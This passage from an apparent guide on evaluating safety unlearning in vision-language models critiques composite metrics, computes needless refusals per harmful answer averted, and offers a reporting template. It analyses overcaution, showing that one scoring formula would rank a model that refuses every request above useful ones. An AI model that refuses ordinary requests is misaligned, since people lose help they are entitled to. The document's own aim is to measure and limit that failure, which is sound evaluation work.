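- **Activation distance** compares the model's activations with those of a model trained without the forget set.
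- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares the two models' output probabilities.

To compare rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Four methods form six pairs. If two metrics agree on the order of four pairs and disagree on two, τ is (4 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.33. τ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Method rankings by forget accuracy and activation distance disagreed slightly more often than they agreed, with an average τ of −0.26. Rankings by forget accuracy, retain accuracy and membership inference agreed fairly well, with τ values of 0.56 to 0.85. Gradient ascent ranked first on membership inference and last on activation distance, so reporting only one of these metrics could make it look like either the best method or the worst.

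The exact values are less reliable than the general finding. In the detailed results for one seed, all four methods had identical forget and retain accuracies on two of the three datasets, so those metrics could not rank the methods there. On the third, forget accuracy was 86.7% for one method and 83.3% for the others, a difference of one answer out of 30.

Khan and colleagues also claim that metrics disagree more for VLMs than for image classifiers, reporting an average τ of 0.086 for VLMs and 0.158 for classifiers. But the ten VLM values they list average about 0.18, which would reverse the comparison.

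A later version of the study, *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, gives stronger evidence that an unlearned model can move closer to a retrained model in its scores but not in its internal workings. It examined 170 unlearned models that still answered at least 70% of retain-set questions. Of these, 132 were closer than the original model to the retrained model in forget and retain accuracy, but 159 were farther from it in their activations.

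### How the unified score works

Khan and colleagues' proposed solution was a single number, the Unified Quality Score (UQS). They measured how well each metric tracked closeness to the retrained model, using a rank correlation ρ. Each metric's weight is its ρ, or 0.01 if ρ is lower than that, divided by the sum for all five metrics. With the resulting weights, the score is:

UQS = 0.656 × RA + 0.304 × (1 − MIA) + 0.014 × [(1 − FA) + e^(−AD/100) + (1 − JS)]

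RA is retain accuracy, MIA is the membership inference result, FA is forget accuracy, AD is activation distance and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Retain accuracy makes up almost two thirds of the score and forget accuracy just over 1%. Khan and colleagues defend this weighting as a result of the data. They argue that forget accuracy was often low because the model had collapsed, which moved it away from the retrained model.

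One of their own datasets provides a test. On UnLOK-VQA, every method failed, and the models still answered 100% of the forget-set questions correctly. Retain accuracy was also 100%, and the membership inference result was zero. For gradient ascent, the formula gives:

0.656 × 1 + 0.304 × 1 + 0.014 × (0 + 0.15 + 0.83) ≈ 0.97

The other methods also score 0.97 or 0.98, so a method that forgets nothing gets a nearly perfect score. Forgetting everything would add only 0.014, the same as raising retain accuracy by about two percentage points.

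The score's overall ranking is also questionable. Training on random labels came first on four of the five metrics, yet gradient ascent had the higher UQS, 0.637 to 0.628. The difference came from the membership inference metric, whose correlation with closeness to the retrained model was not statistically significant (p = 0.189). When Khan and colleagues replaced the weights with 100 random sets, the average τ between rankings was 0.65, which they consider stable. With four methods, a τ of 0.65 means that about one pair in six changed order.

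An evaluator can't simply put ASR into this formula, because its weights depend on a model retrained without the forget set, which safety unlearning usually lacks.

### What a single score can hide

A score made for safety unlearning can also go wrong. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao and colleagues compare settings on VLGuard with:

score = 0.6 × unsafe refusals + 0.2 × safe similarity + 0.2 × (1 − safe refusals)

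Unsafe refusals are the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses or says it can't answer, and safe refusals are the same share for safe requests. Safe similarity measures how close its answers to safe requests are to the expected ones. Yao and colleagues give unsafe refusals the most weight because forgetting is the main goal.

A model that refuses every request would score 0.6 for refusing the unsafe ones and almost nothing else. That is still higher than the 0.4 for a model that answers safe requests perfectly but never refuses, or the 0.58 for one that answers safe requests just as well and refuses 30% of unsafe ones. Yao and colleagues use the score for a compact comparison and don't claim that it measures a model's value, but a developer who used it to choose a model could pick one that refuses everything.

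Averaging several utility tests creates a similar problem. In Chew and colleagues' tests, ascent with retain-set training greatly reduced LLaVA's multiple-choice accuracy on images of retained concepts. But the average of all six retain-set scores rose from 56.8 to 62.6 because the model got better at filling in blanks and writing answers. The average alone would suggest that unlearning had improved the model's other abilities.

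*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for text models, argues for reporting forgetting, robustness and utility separately. In its tests, RMU preserved 99.2% of utility but did not effectively remove the target knowledge.

There is still a case for a single score. A developer who releases one model has traded safety against utility, even if only implicitly, and writing that trade as a formula lets others criticise it. A single score also stops researchers from picking whichever metric favours a new method, and an automatic search over hundreds of settings needs one number to maximise. Khan and colleagues argue that weights based on data are better than weighting all metrics equally, since some metrics are less reliable. They also allow the weights to vary by purpose, such as putting half the weight on forget accuracy and half on membership inference when privacy matters most.

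The way a score combines its parts can prevent some bad trades. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) uses a harmonic mean to rate metrics, so that a high rating requires strength in every part. The same formula could rate models:

harmonic mean = 2 × safety × utility ÷ (safety + utility)

A model with a safety score of 0.95 and a utility score of 0.50 has an ordinary average of 0.725, slightly higher than a model that scores 0.72 on both. But its harmonic mean is only 0.66, below the balanced model's 0.72. A model with no utility has a harmonic mean of zero. The harmonic mean doesn't reflect damage that the utility score leaves out.

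A sensible compromise is to use a combined score to narrow down the settings, require a minimum utility on each test separately, and publish all the score's components. The later version of Khan and colleagues' study similarly recommends reporting a combined score's components, weights and sensitivity.

### One million requests

None of these rules takes account of how often people send harmful requests. Suppose a model receives one million requests. Unlearning lowers its ASR from 40% to 5% and raises needless refusals from 1% to 4%. If h is the share of requests that are harmful, then:

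needless refusals per harmful answer averted = (1 − h) × 0.03 ÷ (h × 0.35)

| Harmful requests | Harmful answers averted | Extra needless refusals | Refusals per harmful answer averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 350 | 29,970 | 86 |
| 1% | 3,500 | 29,700 | 8.5 |
| 5% | 17,500 | 28,500 | 1.6 |

The same model could suit a service that attackers often target but be a poor choice for a homework helper. For a developer who considers one harmful answer as bad as ten needless refusals, the trade is worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of requests are harmful.

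When there are several candidates, the developer should compare each with the next best one as well as with the original. Suppose a milder setting gives an ASR of 10% and needless refusals of 1.5%. With 0.1% of requests harmful, moving from the original to the milder setting adds about 17 needless refusals per harmful answer averted. Moving from there to the stronger setting averts 50 more harmful answers and adds 24,975 needless refusals, or about 500 for each. The average for the whole move from the original to the stronger setting is only 86 because it combines the two steps.

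The two rates have to reflect real traffic. If needless refusals rise from 10% to 40% on a test of alarming but harmless requests, and such requests make up 2% of harmless traffic, the overall rate rises by only 0.6 points, assuming other requests are unaffected. Using the 30-point rise would overstate the increase in needless refusals by a factor of fifty. ASR has the same problem, because most harmful requests in real traffic may be much simpler than benchmark attacks.

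The calculation also treats all harmful answers as equally bad. An insult and usable help with a weapon each count once, so a model could avert thousands of insults while still answering the few most dangerous requests. The developer should repeat the calculation for each type of harm and decide how many needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent one answer of that type. Needless refusals also differ in how much harm they do, since refusing a question about first aid could be dangerous. The calculation also leaves out harmless requests that the model still answers, but less well. If the share of correct answers fell by one percentage point, the model would give about 10,000 more wrong answers per million requests.

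Repeated attempts can increase or reduce the benefit of unlearning. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, ten attempts succeed at least once 99% of the time before unlearning and 40% afterwards. This 59-point gap is larger than the 35-point gap for a single attempt. After fifty attempts, the rates are nearly 100% and 92%, so most of the benefit is gone. Harmless users can also try again, so some needless refusals delay them by only a few seconds.

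Attackers who adapt are harder to include in the formula, because the 5% ASR no longer applies once they find a style of request that works. The share of harmful requests may also rise if people learn that the model is easy to attack, or fall if attackers give up. A developer can use a higher ASR in the formula, such as the rate for the most successful attack that training didn't cover. If that rate is 30% both before and after unlearning, unlearning has not reduced the success of those attacks, but harmless users still have a less useful model.

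### A reporting template

The form below should fit on one page and show results side by side for the original model, the model after SFT and the unlearned model. Each rate should have the number of cases and a confidence interval beside it.

| Entry | What to write |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, compression, and any filters outside the model |
| Unlearning | Method, loss weights, training steps, forget set and retain set |
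| Choice of setting | Settings tried per method, the rule for choosing, and the data used to choose |
| Repeat runs | Number of random seeds, with the lowest and highest result |
| Threat model | What the attacker can send, see and change |
| Harmful requests | Sources, number of clear violations, and overlap with the training data |
| One-shot ASR | Separate rates for typed requests, typed jailbreaks, typographic attacks and split attacks |
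| Best-of-K ASR | K, the temperature, and the rule for combining attempts |
| Judges | Name and version, with error rates against human labels for each model |
| Unseen attacks | ASR for each style kept out of training and selection |
| Degenerate output | Share of answers to harmful and to harmless requests |
| Utility | Short answers, long answers and text-only questions, each reported separately |
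| Needless refusals | Rates on ordinary requests, alarming requests and harmless versions of the attacks |
| Later changes | ASR after compression and after harmless fine-tuning |
| Decision | Utility floor or score, when the developer set it, and which versions failed it |
| Expected use | Assumed share of harmful requests, and needless refusals per harmful answer averted |
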